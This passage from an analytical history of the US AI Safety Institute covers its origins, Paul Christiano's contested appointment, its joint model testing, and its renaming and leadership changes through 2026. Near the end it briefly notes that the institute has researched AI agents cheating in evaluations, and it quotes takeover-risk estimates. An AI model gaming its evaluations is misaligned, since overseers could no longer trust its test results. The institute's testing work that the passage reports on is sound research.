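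RAND and the researchers who wrote about extreme risks were probably not the source of that part of the remit. Civil rights, labour and consumer groups may have influenced it, since Harris met them in July 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. These groups were also outside advocates, although critics of donor influence rarely count them. The meeting is documented, but its effect on the institute is an inference, and Harris may already have shared the groups' views.

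### The British example

Sunak announced his institute on 26 October, six days before the Americans announced theirs under almost the same name. TIME later wrote that Britain had followed a day after Harris, counting from the British institute's formal launch. On 1 November the White House already referred to the UK's "planned AI Safety Institute". Raimondo welcomed the British institute in her speech and then said the United States would create "its own".

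Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that British officials had spoken to the White House and the Commerce Department weekly, and then daily, before the summit. Emran Mian said that the Americans had confirmed "shortly before the summit" that they would create an institute. Neither claimed that Britain had persuaded the Americans, though both were there to explain what the summit had achieved. They may have been tactful, or the Americans may have decided for their own reasons.

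Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) described the institute as "born from international discussions". That is plausible, but American plans could also have influenced the British. British officials may have learned of an American plan before Sunak's speech, which would have given him a reason to announce a British institute first.

The summit also gave the US government a deadline. On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, Harris's press secretary announced that the vice president would give a major policy speech in London on 1 November (Allen, 2023). The timing suggests that the administration wanted to look like a leader in AI and needed something new to announce there, and that an institute with no budget could be created quickly. This would explain why the institute was announced months before it had funding or a director.

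Britain's example more likely explains why a separate institute, with a matching name and a promised British partnership, appeared two days after the order. It probably had little effect on the tasks in the order, which included more than 100 actions and must have taken far longer than a week to prepare. Without the summit, NIST would still have had 270 days to write its guidance, but it might have written it without a new institute.

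## Paul Christiano's appointment and the staffing of the US institute

The US institute had no director for its first three months, and Paul Christiano joined more than five months after it was founded. His hiring therefore can't explain why the institute was founded, but it may help explain what the institute tested and how.

### The leaders named in 2024

The Biden administration named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in February 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five more leaders on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

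| Person | Post at the institute | Last main employer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House | Government |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST | Government |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Nonprofit |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California | University |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department | Government |
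| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University | University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House science office | Government |

Four of the US institute's seven leaders moved from other government jobs, and none came straight from an AI developer, whereas two of the UK institute's four leading experts did. The other three American leaders were outside researchers until they took their posts, but only Christiano came from the AI safety community. Reich is a political theorist, and Russell had earlier managed research programmes for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

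Kelly's background was in economic policy, so much of the technical direction probably fell to Tabassi and Christiano. Rumman Chowdhury told VentureBeat that the chief technology officer needed to be a scientist and that Tabassi was one of the most level-headed people she knew. Christiano's appointment went less smoothly.

### Christiano's career and duties

Christiano finished a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley in 2017 and worked until 2021 at OpenAI, where he led the language model alignment team. He was one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) calls it "a foundational technical AI safety technique". It was also a commercial success, since OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

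Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to do mostly theoretical research on alignment. ARC's evaluations team announced in December 2023 that it was splitting off as METR, so he no longer ran a testing group when he joined the government four months later.

Christiano was an outside researcher before his appointment, but he had worked for OpenAI, advised the British Taskforce and been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He gave up his seat on the trust to join the institute. In a 2023 podcast interview, he estimated a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die.

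NIST assigned Christiano to design and run tests of frontier models, help write guidance on such tests, and advise on measures to make the models safer. The tests were to focus on "capabilities of national security concern", a somewhat different emphasis from that of ARC's evaluations team, which had concentrated on autonomous replication. Someone could perform these duties well without sharing his fear of an AI takeover.

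### The reported revolt

On 7 March 2024, nearly six weeks before Raimondo announced the appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST was in an "internal crisis" over it. Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign, according to at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation".

One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. VentureBeat also reported that Raimondo was said to have made the choice directly, although the post was not political. Employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not responded when VentureBeat published.

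Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the appointment. He said Biden's order had given NIST specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Kaushik also wrote on X that quick hiring deserved celebration because the order set tight deadlines. The deadlines were indeed tight, since NIST had to publish its main guidelines by late July, less than five months away. The institute had also only just received its first money from Congress.

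The other half of his defence is weaker, because Christiano is a computer scientist whose expertise was in testing AI models, not in weapons, and the Department of Energy was responsible for building the tools for weapons tests. It would have been more accurate to say that few people had more experience looking for dangerous abilities in an unreleased model.

Kaushik also had some sympathy for the unhappy scientists. He said NIST was used to careful measurement and was now trying to set up an evaluation programme for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He thought Raimondo should reconsider if she was going to lose NIST's best scientists over one appointment. His complaint is more serious than the one about effective altruism, because it would apply to anyone in Christiano's post. Members of the House Science Committee had made much the same point in December.

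VentureBeat's sources were right that Christiano was about to get the job. Few people outside the government would have known this, so at least one source probably had real access. Some people at NIST were probably upset. But VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to leave, or whether its sources worked at NIST. Although the headline used the word "revolt", the report is consistent with two disgruntled scientists or with fifty.

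VentureBeat reported threats of resignation but named nobody who had left, so the article is not evidence that anyone resigned over Christiano. Its claim that Raimondo chose him herself is plausible, but the official announcement does little to confirm it, because a department's press releases usually credit its secretary with appointments. If she did choose him, the AI safety community got its most senior post in the American government through a politician's decision, possibly against the wishes of the agency's staff.

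Chowdhury had seen the independence of NIST's permanent scientists as a reason to put the institute there. But that independence also gave them reason to resent a colleague whom, according to the article, they believed a cabinet secretary had picked.

### The work of the first staff

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In November it published the results of tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December the results for OpenAI's o1. It ran both sets of tests with the UK institute before the models were released, covering their abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

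Most elements of this programme were in place before Christiano arrived, though it looks like the sort of programme he would have wanted. They were in the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, Biden's order and the UK and US governments' joint-testing agreement of 1 April.

Christiano may have made the agreements with developers easier to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let ARC test their models, so they knew how he worked and could trust him with an unreleased system. But both had already promised to allow government tests, so they would probably have signed even if someone else had been head of AI safety, perhaps a few months later.

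He had more room to influence the design of the tests. The order named the subjects, but not which tasks to set a model, how much help to give it or which results should cause concern. ARC's evaluations team had found with GPT-4 that such choices can change the results, and hardly anyone at NIST had made them before for a general-purpose model. The public record does not separate his contribution from those of Tabassi, the other evaluators or the British institute, which had published its own results on hacking and biology in May 2024.

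The subjects of the tests give some evidence about whether he pulled the institute towards remote risks, as some had feared. Biology and hacking were the government's priorities, and security officials unfamiliar with effective altruism would have chosen them too. The tests of models' ability to do AI research are closer to the AI safety community's concerns, since that ability could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. But the British government had planned such tests before Christiano joined the US institute, so the institute could have got the idea from the British.

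The institute's planned remit included discrimination and privacy, but none of the titles Raimondo announced in April 2024 was specifically about either. Christiano's post, by contrast, came with a written brief on national security. The officials who designed the posts made that choice, which put the most prominent outside recruit on the national security side of the remit.

In November 2024 the institute brought together officials from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce to test for national security risks. By January 2025 it had also published a second draft of guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people would misuse their models.

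### The change of administration

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. This did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left to run a private standards body, so neither organisation had a permanent head.

On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer (2025) concluded in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for".

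Outside groups protested at once. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called them "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an online civil liberties group, said the institute played "a basic, commonsense role". By early 2025 the institute's defenders included people from well outside the AI safety community, and most of them defended it on grounds of security and competition.

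The institute survived, though it is unclear how much these groups contributed to that. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may never have wanted to close the institute. At his confirmation hearing, three weeks before the reports, he had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted voluntary standards for AI like those in cybersecurity. The institute also had support in industry, since most large AI companies had signed up to help with its guidelines.

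In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described it as "industry’s primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". His group had campaigned to save the institute, so he had reason to present the outcome as a success, but he was largely right about the testing. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the renamed body was to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write standards.

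The tone changed more than the testing. Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Discrimination, privacy and loss of control of AI were no longer mentioned. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus that gave little sign the institute had started as a safety body: the adoption of AI across the economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

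### Leadership and publication in 2026

The institute had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns and then switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided on a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post account that Burns was forced out because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

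The official did not explain why the department changed its mind, so both accounts could be true. If the Post was right, experience at a leading developer had begun to count against candidates. In 2024, Christiano's official biography had included his years at OpenAI, and his former seat on Anthropic's trust had not prevented his appointment.

Fall came from government, where he had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He left after about three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Commerce Department had confirmed his resignation. The department gave no public reason and said it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act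 as head in the meantime. Raman was still doing both jobs on 8 November.

The institute's place in the government was changing too. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Agency the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agency would also set up a process for developers to voluntarily submit these models for review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The institute had been doing similar work since 2024.

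Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two senior White House officials about the reports in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June.

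ABC News overstated the change when it wrote in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". NIST has since published material on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for public comment until February 2027. Any pause therefore seems to have affected mainly reports about American models.

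Even before June, the institute had published reports on only a few of its evaluations. In May it said it had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. Secrecy may be sensible when a report would tell people how to misuse a model, but it makes it much harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are good, which was what members of Congress had worried about in 2023.

By November some of the institute's officials were also reporting informally to the White House. Critics told ABC News that political pressure or deference to industry could lead to altered findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money. But its annual appropriation was still no higher than the maximum Congress had set in March 2024.

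The institute's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST gives the institute largely the same duties as in 2025, but now uses "SI" instead of "AI" to describe them.

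### What survived

The part of the early programme that depended on developers' consent has grown. In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced them in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. xAI had not been among the companies that signed up to help the institute in 2024. Developers now frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

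| Part of the work | Under the first staff | Late in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; earlier agreements renegotiated |
| National security tests | Biology, hacking, software and AI development | Continue, with chemical weapons also named |
| Other agencies | TRAINS Taskforce set up | TRAINS Taskforce still active; the NSA has its own role |
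| Work with the UK institute | Joint tests of two models | Continues |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Regular assessments of Chinese models |
| Discrimination and privacy | Part of the planned remit | Absent from the list of duties |

Outside organisations still supply some of the institute's expertise. It has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that also worked for the British Taskforce in 2023. Some of the institute's work is also closer to the AI safety community's fear of losing control of AI than its official list of duties would suggest. It has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and its guidance on incidents in training covers a stage when the public is not using the model.

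Christiano stayed through the change of administration and became a senior technical adviser. In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, writing in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he wanted to find ways of predicting a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He did not present the move as a protest against the administration, and he kept a government post one day a week. More than two years of official testing had not reassured him. He put the chance that existing safety methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%, and gave a similar estimate for an AI takeover.

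In September he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board too, but he is only a non-voting observer there. He now leads a nonprofit, helps to oversee a developer and advises the government, so he no longer fits into one group under the employment rule. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part in any of the institute's model evaluations or in any of its work that concerns OpenAI.
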